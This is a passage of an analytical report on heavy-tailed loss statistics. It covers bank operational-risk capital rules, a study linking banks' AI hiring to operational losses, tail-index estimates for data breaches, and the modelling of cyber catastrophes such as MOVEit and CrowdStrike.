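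Some evidence goes against this explanation. An analysis of more than 42,000 losses on the website of the European Banking Authority (EBA) found only a weak relationship between a bank's size and its mean loss, although the banks' sizes did not vary much. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007) avoided pooling by analysing six large banks separately, and found that losses of the same type looked quite similar across banks.

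Researchers disagree more about business lines. Leandri, a discussant from the Bank of Italy, summarised another of de Fontnouvelle's papers as finding that the severity of large losses does not vary across lines. The EBA analysis found that lines differ considerably at the 99.9% level. If they do, a bank that pools its lines to get more data is combining losses whose tails differ.

Contamination means that the data include a few losses from a different source. Suppose that 99% of a bank's losses follow the running example with α = 3, and the other 1% follow it with α = 0.8. Most losses above about $81,000 come from that 1%. At 20 losses a year, the contamination raises the 99.9th percentile of the yearly loss from under $1 million to about $7.5 million.

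Whether the higher figure is wrong depends on where the 1% came from. If those losses are recording errors, or belong to a business the bank has since closed, the bank should remove them. If the bank could suffer them again, they are its main risk, and the other 99% of its records contain almost no information about them. A statistical test can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to look at the individual losses.

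### The g-and-h alternative

Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argued that the choice of curve was part of the problem. They compared several severity distributions on losses from American banks and preferred one called g-and-h, which transforms a standard normal variable Z:

X = A + B · [(e^(gZ) − 1)/g] · e^(hZ²/2)

A and B set the location and scale, g controls skewness, and h controls the tail. If h is zero, the loss is a shifted lognormal. If h is positive, the loss has a power-law tail with α = 1/h, so the mean is finite when h is below 1.

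The curve approaches that limit very slowly. With g = 2, h = 0.2 and A = 0, for example, the true tail index is 5, so the tail is light by the standards of this subject. But around the costliest 2% of losses, the survival function falls as if α were 1.0. The apparent α is 1.3 around the costliest one in a thousand and only 1.7 around the costliest one in a million. An analyst who assumed a pure power law above the 98th percentile would conclude that the mean was infinite or nearly so.

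So two curves can match on a bank's recorded losses and still imply completely different amounts of capital. The limit theorem supports the generalized Pareto distribution only above a high enough threshold, and in this example no realistic dataset reaches one. But there is also no theorem that bank losses follow a g-and-h distribution.

Dutta and Perry judged the candidate models partly on whether they gave realistic capital figures, and the extreme value fits did badly on this test for some banks. The test is a reasonable way to catch a broken model, since no bank can lose many times its total assets, but it weakens the result as evidence about the tail. If an analyst rejects models because their capital figures are too high, the remaining models will give lower figures whether or not the risk is low.

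### The withdrawal of internal models

According to Regalert, a site that republishes regulatory material, the Basel Committee expected in its 2011 guidelines that banks' methods would converge on a narrower range over time. In March 2016 the Committee instead proposed abolishing the AMA. It said that the approach was too complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too widely for their results to be comparable, which had reduced confidence in capital ratios. It did not cite infinite means, but a capital figure that changes by a factor of 2.7 when ξ changes by 0.1 is hard to compare across banks.

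That June, Moscadelli (2016), in *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test*, told a banking conference in Rome that the Committee planned to keep one basic component of the AMA, the collection of loss data. The final standard, agreed in December 2017, replaced all three Basel II methods with a single formula:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The first factor depends on a measure of the bank's income and activity. It is 12% of that measure up to €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above. The second factor brings in past losses:

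multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years, and BIC is the business indicator component. When the two are equal, the multiplier is 1. If LC is ten times BIC, the multiplier is only about 2.1. The formula therefore dampens the effect on the multiplier when a single enormous loss raises the ten-year average, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a tail index.

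National regulators may also fix the multiplier at 1, so that past losses have no effect on capital. The European Union did this when it introduced the new method in January 2025. The United Kingdom has chosen the same option and plans to start in January 2027. US regulators proposed their own version in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025, so the old rule still applied to the largest American banks. The new formula makes capital more predictable but does not measure the tail any better. It assumes that risk grows with the size of the business and does not estimate how bad the worst year could be.

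### AI investment and losses at American banks

McLemore and Mihov, who presented their study at the Boston Fed in 2025, came closer than anyone else discussed so far to measuring how AI affects a firm's losses. They used confidential supervisory records of 259,408 operational losses of at least $20,000 at 36 large American bank holding companies from 2010 to 2018. They measured each company's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose résumés showed AI skills, then tested whether companies with a higher share later lost more relative to their assets, controlling for size, growth, profitability and other characteristics.

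A share one standard deviation higher was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median company. The increase came from external fraud, from failures in dealing with clients and products, and, less certainly, from system failures. Contrary to the study's prediction, there was no significant effect on errors in executing and processing transactions, the category that would include many mistakes by a payment agent. The effect was smaller at companies with strong risk management.

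Something else about these companies, such as a taste for risk, might explain both the hiring and the losses. McLemore and Mihov therefore used only the variation in AI staff that came from companies' older hiring links with universities strong in AI research. The estimated effect was then about twice as large. In a separate test, losses rose about a year after a company expanded its AI staff, with no significant effect later. McLemore and Mihov interpret this as temporary trouble during adoption.

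The study examines large losses but doesn't estimate a tail index. The table combines the study's figures with two calculations based on them. The α column uses the formula for shares from the running example to give the tail index at which a pure Pareto distribution would be as concentrated as the study's losses.

| Losses counted | Share of all losses, relative to assets | Matching Pareto α | Increase in number per standard deviation of AI staff |
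|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest 10% | 93% | 1.03 | 22% |
| Costliest 5% | 90% | 1.04 | 27% |
| Costliest 1% | 82% | 1.05 | 30% |

Just 1% of the losses make up 82% of the total, which fits Moscadelli's finding of tails near α = 1. This concentration also bears on the pooling argument, because the losses are already divided by each company's assets, so differences in size alone can't explain it. The matching values of α are only rough, since a wide lognormal could produce similar shares, and a sample tends to understate the concentration when the tail is this heavy.

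The increases in the last column are larger for rarer losses, which could mean that AI makes the tail heavier, but only very slightly. Under a power law, the rise from 22% to 30% between the costliest 10% and the costliest 1% of losses corresponds to a fall in α of about 3%, for example from 1.05 to 1.02, which sampling error could easily explain. The costliest 1% also contribute about 84% of the estimated increase in total losses, almost the same as their share of the total. On this evidence, AI investment was associated with more losses and somewhat larger ones, while the shape of the distribution stayed about the same.

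A tail this heavy also casts doubt on the 24% figure. The usual significance tests for a regression on total losses assume a finite variance, which losses with α near 1 don't have, so a few huge legal settlements could drive the result. McLemore and Mihov also ran the regression on the logarithm of losses, which is much less sensitive to extremes, and found an increase of about 30%, so the direction of the effect looks fairly secure.

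It is much less clear how far the result carries over to AI agents. The data end in 2018, before companies deployed agents built on large language models, and they cover losses at companies that hired AI specialists rather than losses that an AI system caused. The study's highest threshold is also far below the extremes that mattered under Basel II. The average company in the sample had about 1,000 losses a year, so its 99.9% yearly loss corresponds to roughly the costliest one in a million losses, while the study's highest threshold is the costliest one in a hundred.

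## Data breaches and cyber losses at single organisations

Cyber losses are a type of operational loss, but public databases of them cover organisations of every kind and often count the people affected instead of the cost. Most estimates of α are near or below 1. The evidence for an infinite mean is much stronger for the number of stolen records than for dollar losses, and in both cases it depends heavily on the choice of database and threshold.

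### Identity thefts from 2000 to 2008

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. The size of an event is the number of identities lost, such as credit card or social security numbers. The largest event, an attack on the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities.

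For breaches with more than 70,000 victims, the survival function followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1 over more than three orders of magnitude. A breach ten times as large was only about five times rarer. Under this fit, the mean number of victims per breach is infinite.

To test the power law, Maillart and Sornette compared it with a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential. Above a threshold u its survival function is

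S(V) = exp(−(V^c − u^c)/d)

Here c controls how quickly the tail falls and d sets the scale. When c is close to zero, V^c − u^c is close to c·u^c·ln(V/u), and the curve becomes a power law with α = c·u^c/d. Because the stretched exponential has an extra parameter, it always fits at least as well as the power law, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It was for thresholds below 70,000, but above that the power law was enough. This does not rule out a lognormal, which belongs to a different family of curves.

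Below the threshold, the list contains fewer breaches than the power law predicts. Maillart and Sornette attribute this to incomplete records. Criminals had infected millions of home computers by then, and each infection could lead to a small theft, but the list includes almost no thefts of that size.

The number of events grew faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of sizes hardly changed. But with α below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of events. At α = 0.7, doubling the number of events typically multiplies the total number of victims by about 2.7. The internet can therefore seem to be getting more dangerous even when breaches arrive at a constant rate and the distribution of their sizes stays the same.

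### How breaches grow with the organisation

Maillart and Sornette also had data on the size of 269 universities and 105 public companies, based on the number of people at each. They estimated that the 99% quantile of breach size rose roughly as S^1.3, where S is the size of the organisation. If one organisation is ten times larger than another, its worst breaches are about 20 times larger. They suggest that bigger organisations may store more records per employee, attract more attackers, or have more points of entry.

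This scaling can account for the tail index. Suppose that a breach at an organisation of size S can't exceed C·S^1.3, for some constant C. Then a breach with more than V victims can happen only at organisations larger than (V/C)^(1/1.3). Since firm sizes roughly follow a power law with α near 1, the share of organisations that could suffer such a breach falls as V^(−0.77). If breach sizes within one organisation follow a power law with exponent b₁ up to its maximum, the two effects add:

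α = b₁ + 0.77

Since the measured α is 0.7 ± 0.1, b₁ must be close to zero. Once attackers are inside an organisation, they are about as likely to take a huge number of records as a few. Maillart and Sornette therefore recommend internal barriers, so that one break-in does not expose everything.

If this explanation is right, the infinite mean comes from pooling organisations of different sizes, as it might for banks. Any one firm's expected breach size is finite, because the firm can't lose more records than it holds. An insurer whose customers range from small clinics to global retailers faces a tail much closer to the pooled one. The largest breach an AI agent could cause would presumably depend on the data and accounts it can reach, which the firm can restrict.

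### Evidence for lighter tails

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), instead fitted breach sizes with a lognormal, whose moments are all finite. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023), cite the same study as finding no upward trend in the size or frequency of breaches from 2005 to 2015. They also mention work by Woods and colleagues (2021) in which a light-tailed gamma distribution performed better than the heavy-tailed alternatives.

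But a wide lognormal can look like a power law, and cyber losses vary enough for this to matter. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) lists 668 dollar losses for the information industry from Advisen, a commercial database, with a median of $37,740 and quartiles of $5,290 and $1 million. A lognormal with the same median and the same ratio between its quartiles has a standard deviation of about 3.9 on the log scale. If we drew losses from that lognormal, the Hill estimator would give an α of about 0.6 for the costliest 5% and about 0.8 for the costliest 1%.

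This lognormal has a finite mean of about $70 million, but half of that mean comes from losses above $130 billion, so no realistic sample could reveal it. A finite mean can therefore be almost as hard to estimate as an infinite one. The 668 losses average $12 million, and a single loss of $5 billion makes up 62% of their total. Without that loss, the average would be $4.6 million.

The most direct case for a finite mean comes from French police records. Dacorogna and colleagues analysed cybercrime complaints received between July 2015 and April 2019 by the Gendarmerie, which covers mainly rural and suburban areas. About 61,000 of the 208,000 complaints listed a positive amount of damage. The median was €522 and the largest was €8.1 million. Using an automatic algorithm, they placed the start of the tail at €9,999 and estimated ξ = 0.81, which means α = 1.24 (95% interval 1.21 to 1.26). They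 concluded that the expected loss is finite, so the risk meets this condition for insurance.

Other methods estimate a heavier tail from the same data. Maximum likelihood gave ξ = 0.98, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.04, and the Hill estimator gave 0.96, with an interval that also extends past 1, the point at which the expected loss becomes infinite. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their own estimate because its curve follows the largest losses more closely, while the other two overestimate them. However, at a less extreme level, their model puts the 99.5% VaR at 13 times the average loss, when the observed figure is 25 times. The narrow interval around 1.24 reflects how stable one method is across subsamples, but not the larger uncertainty about which method to use.

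These complaints also come mostly from individuals rather than companies, and 87.5% of the losses of €500 or more are cases of fraud. A person's savings limit what a fraudster can take, so a lighter tail in these losses would not contradict a heavier tail in company losses.

### Three databases compared

Eling and colleagues applied the same methods to three databases of incidents at organisations. The Advisen database contained 5,789 incidents with a known dollar loss and about 91,000 with a known number of affected accounts. SAS OpRisk, which covers operational losses above $100,000, contained 2,123 cyber incidents. The database from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit group, contained 6,733 breaches, with their size measured only in records.

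They ranked the largest losses in each group and estimated α from the regression

log(rank − 1/2) = a − α · log(size)

Subtracting one half from the rank reduces the bias in small samples. They separated malicious incidents, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosure. The table lists their preferred estimates beside those from the two studies above.

| Data | Unit | Tail used | α | Interval |
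|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity thefts, 2000–2008 | victims | above 70,000 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, malicious | records | 572 largest | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, negligent | records | 1,218 largest | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Advisen, malicious | accounts | 332 largest | 0.82 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Advisen, negligent | accounts | 27 largest | 0.74 | 0.35–1.14 |
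| Advisen, malicious | dollars | 87 largest | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | dollars | 34 largest | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS OpRisk, malicious | dollars | 67 largest | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS OpRisk, negligent | dollars | 43 largest | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| French complaints, automatic algorithm | euros | above €9,999 | 1.24 | 1.21–1.26 |
| French complaints, maximum likelihood | euros | above €9,999 | 1.02 | 0.97–1.08 |

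Seven of the eight estimates by Eling and colleagues are below 1, which is why they describe cyber risk as having an infinite mean in most cases. Three of the four intervals for records and accounts exclude 1, but only one of the intervals for dollars does, and it is based on just 34 losses. The dollar estimates are close to the 1.05 and 1.11 that the same method gave for operational losses in SAS OpRisk unrelated to computers. On this evidence, the cost of a cyber incident has about the same kind of tail as the cost of other operational failures.

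An AI agent's mistakes would usually count as negligent incidents. Eling and colleagues argue that negligent incidents can be more extreme than attacks, because an attacker usually goes after particular data while an internal error can affect everything in a system. Their dollar estimates are inconclusive, because negligent losses have the heavier tail in Advisen but the lighter one in SAS OpRisk, and all four intervals overlap.

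Eling and colleagues compared the whole distribution of losses from year to year and found no general shift towards more severe losses. Malicious losses in Advisen moved lower after 2003 and higher after 2018, while those in SAS OpRisk moved lower after 2003 and did not shift again. Negligent losses became smaller in both datasets. Most of these shifts were significant only under the less strict of two tests. The researchers think that a growing number of small incidents kept the overall distribution from moving up. However, Jung (2021), whom they cite, found rapid growth in severity after 2014.

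Advisen took an average of 836 days to add an incident after its first notice, so its database always undercounts incidents in the most recent years. After correcting for this delay, Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over about two decades.

The tail itself may have shifted slightly. In the paper's results section, the tail becomes a little lighter for malicious dollar losses and heavier for negligent ones, most clearly when losses are measured in records. The introduction reverses the two trends in the tail index, an easy mistake to make because the index falls as the tail gets heavier.

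### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is the unit of measurement, which can be records or dollars. If the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records raised to the power γ, then α for dollars is α for records divided by γ. For example, if α for records is 0.7 and a breach of ten times as many records costs five times as much, then γ is about 0.7 and α for dollars is about 1.

Eling and colleagues conclude that tails are heavier for records than for money, and point to the rapid growth of data storage. But nearly all the support for this conclusion comes from one database. Within Advisen, malicious incidents have an α of 0.82 for accounts and 0.90 for dollars, while for negligent incidents α is higher for accounts than for dollars. The difference in α between Advisen and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse is much larger, even though both count people's records. The choice of database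 seems to matter at least as much as the unit.

The choice of threshold alone can determine whether the estimated mean is finite. For the number of accounts affected by malicious incidents in the Advisen data, four automatic rules for choosing the threshold gave tail index estimates of 0.64, 0.82, 0.84 and 1.29. Only the last implies a finite mean.

In one of their methods, Peters and colleagues fit a Pareto distribution to every loss in an industry and get an α between 0.09 and 0.38. This is the Hill estimator with the threshold at the smallest loss, so a very small minimum pulls α down. In the information industry, the smallest loss is $1 and α is 0.09. Such an estimate mostly measures the distance between a trivial loss and an ordinary one, and contains very little information about the tail.

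A tail index can't be interpreted without its definition and the threshold used in the fit. Peters and colleagues use the term for both α and ξ, which is especially confusing when the value is very small. Suppose someone reports a "Pareto index" of 0.19 for the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data without defining it. If it is α, a breach ten times as large is about 1.5 times rarer and the mean is infinite. If it is ξ, α is about 5.3, a breach ten times as large is about 180,000 times rarer, and the mean is finite. Neither reading matches the 0.43 to 0.50 in the table, although a fit that starts from the smallest breach could easily produce an α as low as 0.19.

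Reporting bias can also distort the estimate of α if the chance of a loss being reported varies with its size within the tail. Missing small losses don't affect the estimate if the fit starts above them. But if the chance that a loss of size x enters a database rises as x^0.2, a true α of 1.1 will look like 0.9, and a finite mean will look infinite.

Eling and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by comparing incidents in the six months before and after American states began to require firms to disclose breaches. If firms had been hiding small breaches, the laws should have brought more of them into the data. Losses, accounts affected and firm size showed no clear change. This is some reassurance about the data on breached records, but much less about the data on dollar losses, because firms that must report a breach need not report its cost. Advisen has a dollar figure for fewer than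 5% of malicious incidents and only 2% of negligent ones, and the costs that become public may well be the larger ones.

The reported amounts contain errors. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest French complaints by hand and found that most of the mistakes came from a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. Victims also tend to report round numbers, so the algorithm's threshold of €9,999 may partly reflect a cluster of claims for exactly €10,000.

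The term "cyber loss" covers different kinds of events. Almost half of the Advisen incidents with a known dollar loss are privacy violations, and most privacy cases in the database concern companies that contacted consumers without permission. Eling and colleagues separated these cases from other incidents when they estimated tails. Peters and colleagues grouped losses by industry, which puts a lawsuit over unwanted phone calls in the same sample as a theft of customer data.

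### From tail error to insurance premiums

Peters and colleagues examined how much these uncertainties affect the price of insurance. They particularly distrusted the largest entries in Advisen, a few of which can determine the whole tail estimate. A recorded loss of a billion dollars or more is often a rounded total of many direct and indirect costs, and court awards may never be paid in full.

They therefore used a trimmed version of the Hill estimator. Let x₁ be the largest loss, x₂ the next largest and so on, with k losses above a threshold u. To ignore the m largest, the estimator puts the next one, x₍m+1₎, in place of each of them and adjusts the divisor:

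ξ = [m · ln(x₍m+1₎/u) + ln(x₍m+1₎/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)] / (k − m)

If the losses really follow a power law, trimming makes the estimate noisier but does not change it on average.

To turn ξ into a price, they imagined a company with $1 billion of wealth and a one-year policy that pays up to $100 million of each loss. The premium P is the most that a risk-averse company would pay, which is the amount that makes it equally well off with and without the policy:

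E[u(w − ΣX)] = E[u(w − P − ΣX + Σ min(X, 0.1w))]

Here w is the company's wealth, the sums run over its losses, and u is now a utility function, for which they used the logarithm. They solved the equation by simulation for the five industries with the most recorded losses.

| Industry | Largest fall in premium after trimming |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% |
| Administrative and support services | 93% |
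| Information | 99.3% |
| Professional and technical services | 99.5% |
| Public administration | 99.6% |

In the first two industries, ξ fell well below 1 as soon as any losses were trimmed. In the terms used here, the mean went from infinite to finite, though Peters and colleagues call this a switch from a heavy to a light tail. In the other three industries, the tail stayed very heavy and the estimates kept changing with the threshold.

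The falls are large partly because the expected payout is sensitive to α. In the running example with a limit of $100 million, the expected payout per loss drops by 81%, from about $275,000 at α = 0.8 to $52,000 at α = 1.2. The limit keeps the expected payout finite in both cases, but the insurer can still misjudge it by choosing the wrong α. Risk aversion adds to the effect, because the company will pay extra to avoid ruin. The logarithm is undefined once losses exceed the company's wealth, so with a very heavy tail the premium depends on how the simulation treats bankruptcy.

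The study shows how much the premium changes when the analyst distrusts the largest losses, but it doesn't establish which of those losses are wrong, so the lower premiums should not be read as the correct ones. In the finance and administrative industries, the fall in ξ does suggest that the largest losses are unusual. If the losses were lognormal, trimming would have raised ξ, because a lognormal tail gets thinner further out. The top losses in these industries are larger than the rest of the tail would predict. As with contaminated bank data, they may be errors or they may be the main risk, and trimming is right only if they are errors.

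Peters and colleagues also priced a portfolio spread equally across the five industries, using four different estimates of how closely losses in them move together. The choice of estimate changed the quarterly premium by only about 8%, far less than trimming did. The portfolio's quarterly VaR was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the weighted sum of the industries' separate VaRs, so pooling the industries made the risk worse on this measure. That result came from a model in which extreme losses in different industries have no special tendency to occur together.

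## Cyber events that hit many organisations at once

The incidents in those databases mostly struck one organisation at a time. Insurers worry more about a single cause that hits thousands of customers in the same week, such as a worm or a faulty update to software (or an AI model) that they all use. Such events are rare, and few have reliable loss estimates. To get more data, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found smaller events of the same kind in insurance claims and extrapolated from them to larger ones. Their fit has a tail index of about 0.74 for the number of victims rather than the dollar loss.

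### What past catastrophes cost

The study builds on the dataset in Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026). It covers 24 events between 1998 and 2024, each of which hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer gathered 93 published estimates and chose one figure per event, and he acknowledges that some are weak. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he had only a range from $250 million to "Several Billion" and chose $1 billion. The two largest figures, about $73 billion each for the SoBig and MyDoom worms, rely on estimates from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear.

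Losses from recent events are almost as hard to estimate. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Five weeks later, Fortune (2017) reported a damage estimate of $850 million from Cyence, a firm that measures cyber risk for insurers. The White House later put the damage at $10 billion, nearly 12 times as much.

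A faulty update from a security company, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (Parametrix, 2024) counted only direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Johansmeyer preferred Cyence's estimate of $1.7 billion for the whole event, partly because insurers told him the total was not far above the insured loss (*Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*). But Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, and Gorelick (2024) reported similar expectations from a reinsurance broker and a modelling firm. If they were right, the insured loss is a poor guide to the total. Trout and colleagues cite a figure far above both estimates, tens of billions of dollars in the United States alone.

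| Event | Johansmeyer's choice | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $850 million; $3 billion to $57 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $1 billion | $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $5.4 billion |

MOVEit is a file-transfer program that attackers used to steal data from its users. The high estimates of the loss come from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165. Johansmeyer points out that a loss that large would have cost one small reinsurer nearly 80% of its yearly premium, so he instead used a figure of $1 billion from private conversations with insurers. For Change Healthcare, a payment processor that ransomware took offline for months, he used an early forecast. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, had costs of $3.1 billion from the attack in 2024, according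 to Healthcare Dive. That figure leaves out the losses of clinics and hospitals, to which UnitedHealth lent $9 billion, according to *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Finding smaller events in insurance claims

Henderson and colleagues used Google's Gemini, a language model, to label cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 as one-offs or parts of wider events, based on written descriptions of the claims. The model also named each event. A second pass merged different names for the same event, and the researchers made some corrections by hand. After dropping events with only one victim, they had more than 150 events linked to over 5,000 claims. Four were catastrophes of about $1 billion or more: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike and an attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. The rest are the "cyber kittens" of the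 title, a pun on "cat", insurers' abbreviation for catastrophe.

To check the labels, they read 300 random claims that the model had tied to an event and 300 that it had called one-offs. They found four mistakes in the first group (two claims assigned to the wrong event and two that were really one-offs) and none in the second. This is good evidence that the labels are accurate for large events, but weaker evidence for small ones, since a random sample of claims comes mostly from the events with the most victims. Finding no mistakes in 300 one-offs is also compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%, which could hide many small events if there are very many one-off claims.

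Henderson and colleagues measured the size of each event by counting the organisations that filed a claim for it, giving more weight to years with fewer claims in the dataset. They did not use the dollar amounts in the claims because a policy pays only the part of a loss between its deductible and its limit, and the amounts on open claims are provisional.

All four catastrophes ranked in the top ten by this measure, so victim counts help separate very costly events from the rest. Among the four, however, victim counts match costs poorly. MOVEit had the most victims but is tied with CDK, in seventh place, for the lowest cost in Johansmeyer's dataset.

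Uninsured victims don't appear in the count. If insurance covered about the same share of victims in every event, all the large counts would shrink in proportion and α would stay the same. But an event concentrated in a poorly insured industry or country would look too small relative to other events.

### The fit and its rivals

Henderson and colleagues applied the test of Clauset and colleagues to the weighted counts, and it did not reject a power law (p = 0.52). The fitted exponent of 1.74 is for the probability density, so the tail index as defined here is 0.74.

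They describe the result as a 5- to 7-fold drop in probability for each tenfold rise in size. It matters whether this refers to the density or to the survival function, and one of their equations is confusing on the point. It gives the drop as 10^(−1.74) ≈ 0.183, but 0.183 is really 10^(−0.74). The density would fall by a factor of about 55. The drop they report is therefore in the survival function, and we can convert it directly:

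α = log₁₀(drop per tenfold rise)

A 5-fold drop gives α = 0.70 and a 7-fold drop gives α = 0.85. The mean number of victims is infinite anywhere in this range, unless something limits the size of an event.

The lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fit about as well, and both have finite means. The density of a power law with a cutoff is proportional to x^(−a) · e^(−λx), so it follows a power law at first and then falls exponentially. Henderson and colleagues drew 10,000 resampled datasets and compared the curves on each. The average log-likelihood ratio was −0.64 against the lognormal and −0.34 against the power law with a cutoff, where a negative value favours the alternative, but the average p-values were far from significant.

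The negative value for the cutoff means little because that curve, like the stretched exponential, has an extra parameter. The lognormal does not, so its small lead is real, though inconclusive. Such tests are usually inconclusive with only about 150 events, and fewer above the fitted minimum. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. That is sensible for a stress test, but it means the infinite mean comes partly from their choice of curve.

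A fitted α below 1 implies an infinite mean, but the number of organisations in the world is finite, so the number an event can hit has a maximum. The fit doesn't show where that maximum is, and the expected loss depends heavily on it. In Henderson and colleagues' worst case, a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion and happens every 4.2 years, and losses above that amount follow α = 0.74. Under these assumptions, events up to $200 billion contribute $3.1 billion a year to the expected loss. Including events up to $2 trillion raises this to $6.8 billion, and including those up to $20 trillion raises it to $13.5 billion.

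### From victims to dollars

These dollar amounts assume that an event with ten times as many victims costs ten times as much. More generally, the loss L may grow as a power γ of the number of victims V, so that L = c · V^γ. As with stolen records, the tail index for dollars is then α/γ, because

P(L > x) = P(V > (x/c)^(1/γ)), which is proportional to x^(−α/γ)

With α = 0.74, the expected loss is finite only if γ is below 0.74. The value of γ also changes the size of the extreme event that Henderson and colleagues are trying to price.

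| γ | α for dollars | Loss with 100 times MOVEit's victims, if MOVEit cost $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.06 | $50 billion |
| 1 | 0.74 | $200 billion |
| 1.3 | 0.57 | $800 billion |

Henderson and colleagues assume a noisy relationship between the number of victims and cost but do not estimate γ. They cite research in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. If the same holds for the cost per victim, γ is below 1.

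NotPetya suggests a reason why it could be above 1. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight public companies that the malware hit directly, with reported costs totalling about $1.8 billion. It used supply chain data to compare the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies hit directly. A count of organisations whose own systems failed would miss these customers. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, so if a larger event also disables the alternatives, the cost per victim may rise with the size of the event.

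A heavy tail in the victims' individual losses would have a similar effect. If one victim's loss has a tail index b below 1, the sum of V independent losses typically grows as V^(1/b). Eling and colleagues estimated a tail index of 0.90 for malicious incidents in Advisen. Using that value for b makes γ 1.1 and lowers the tail index for dollar losses to 0.67.

Ordinary variation in cost between events matters less. Parametrix estimated the average CrowdStrike loss at $6 million for a large manufacturer and $143 million for an airline, so two events with the same number of victims can have very different totals. This variation doesn't change the tail index as long as it has a lighter tail than the victim counts and is unrelated to them, but it makes predictions for individual events much less accurate.

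As a rough check, we can apply the Hill estimator directly to Johansmeyer's 24 inflation-adjusted losses. With a threshold of $800 million, α is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. With a threshold of $10 billion, only ten events remain, and α is about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.3. The lower estimate is probably too low, since Johansmeyer notes that smaller events get little public attention and his list may be missing some. The higher estimate is consistent with either a finite or an infinite mean.

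### An event every 206 years

To estimate how often larger events occur, Henderson and colleagues multiplied the yearly number of events above the fitted minimum by the probability that one of them exceeds a given size. The reciprocal of that product is the return period, the average time between events at least that large. They repeated this for the power law fitted to each of the 10,000 resampled datasets. The last column below instead scales up a return period of 4.2 years using the single best fit, α = 0.74.

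| Size relative to MOVEit | Mean return period (years) | Standard deviation | Scaled with α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 40.2 | 23 |
| 100 | 205.9 | 621.0 | 127 |
| 250 | 474.1 | 1,904.4 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | 697 |

The main result is that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit has a mean return period of 206 years and would cause a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion. The standard deviation of the simulated return periods is three times their mean, so a minority of very long ones pulls the average up. If the simulated values were roughly lognormal, their median would be only about 65 years. An insurer would do better to average the yearly probabilities across the fits, which always gives a higher risk than dividing one by the average return period.

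The last row doesn't fit the others. When we average over several power laws, the return period has to rise at least as steeply between large sizes as between smaller ones. The slope between 100 and 250 therefore implies a return period of at least about 1,670 years for the 1,000-fold event, not 906. The study does not explain the discrepancy, so the row is unreliable.

The dollar range is also narrower than the evidence supports, because it corresponds to a cost of $1 billion to $2.5 billion for MOVEit. The highest published estimate for MOVEit is $15.8 billion, though Johansmeyer has good reasons for doubting it. If it were right, an event 100 times larger would cost about $1.6 trillion.

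All of this comes from five years of claims. The largest event in the data had a size of 1, so the 100-fold event is 100 times larger than any the model was fitted to. The model reproduces the frequency of MOVEit-sized events, one in five years, but the data used to fit it included MOVEit, so this is hardly an independent test.

The historical record is a better test, and the model fits part of it poorly. The model predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues, valuing MOVEit at $1 billion, counted nine such events in the catastrophe dataset since 1998. In the model's defence, they point out that 82% of the dataset's losses came between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 cost ten times as much as CrowdStrike.

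This reply is fair if the early years of the commercial internet were a different era. Johansmeyer thinks they were, and that security has matured since. The early estimates are also among the least reliable. But if the rate of catastrophes can fall that much in a decade, it could also rise again, and the claims from 2020 to 2024 contain no information about whether it will.

### Could insurers bear it?

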